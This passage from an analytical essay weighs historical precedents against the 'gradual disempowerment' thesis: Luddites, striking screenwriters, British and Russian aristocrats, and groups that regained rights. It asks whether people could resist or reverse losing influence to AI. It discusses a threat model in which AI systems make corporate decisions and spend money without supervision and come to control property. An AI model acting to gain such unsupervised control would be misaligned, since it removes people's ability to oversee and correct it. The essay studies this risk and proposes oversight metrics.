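Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as too passive. He points out that they describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself, but few ways people might stop it. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organized resistance.

Troops suppressed both movements, so the movements are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. Some skilled workers have done better against AI. American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Like the dockworkers of 1960, they bargained while employers still needed them.

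Opposition can also grow before many people lose their jobs. 聯合新聞網's *AI搶工作？*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Ben Casselman, reports that the American midterm elections of November 2026 showed widespread hostility to AI, especially to data centers. Technology shares fell sharply that week because investors feared the backlash would slow construction. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

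The elections support his view that voters will not simply wait. But opposing a data center is easier than agreeing on who should control AI or share its profits. Resistance is most likely to matter if people agree on what to demand while companies and governments still depend on their cooperation.

### Are aristocrats a better model?

Some critics find the decline of Europe's aristocrats more reassuring than the other precedents. British aristocrats lost most of their power as the economy grew, but few became poor, and most other people gained. Humans might likewise live well off their property and by trading with AI systems that have become more powerful than them. Some of these critics add that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, a question these histories cannot settle.

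Duvenaud treats the same case as a warning. He says English aristocrats had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This exaggerates their failure. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines. Landowners were still very powerful more than a century later.

British aristocrats kept much of their wealth partly because the manufacturers and bankers who gained power alongside them also owned property and relied on the same courts. Russian nobles lost nearly everything after the 1917 revolution, when the new rulers abolished private ownership of land. The British precedent is a good guide only if whoever controls AI, whether people or the systems themselves, still needs laws that protect everyone's property.

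### Could people regain lost influence?

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence to AI could be effectively irreversible. Black Southerners regained the vote after roughly 70 years, and Washington's tribes regained their fishing rights after about a century, but both had help from a federal government that could overrule their opponents. If nearly everyone lost influence, there might be no powerful outsiders left to help. Kulveit and colleagues add that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they ran on human work, but an automated state might not collapse.

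*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow change would give people time to understand the problem, and that if everyone were losing, everyone would want to fix it. But each company or country could still gain by carrying on while others stopped.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would be useful only if they changed noticeably while voters, workers and courts could still respond, and nobody has shown that they would change that early.
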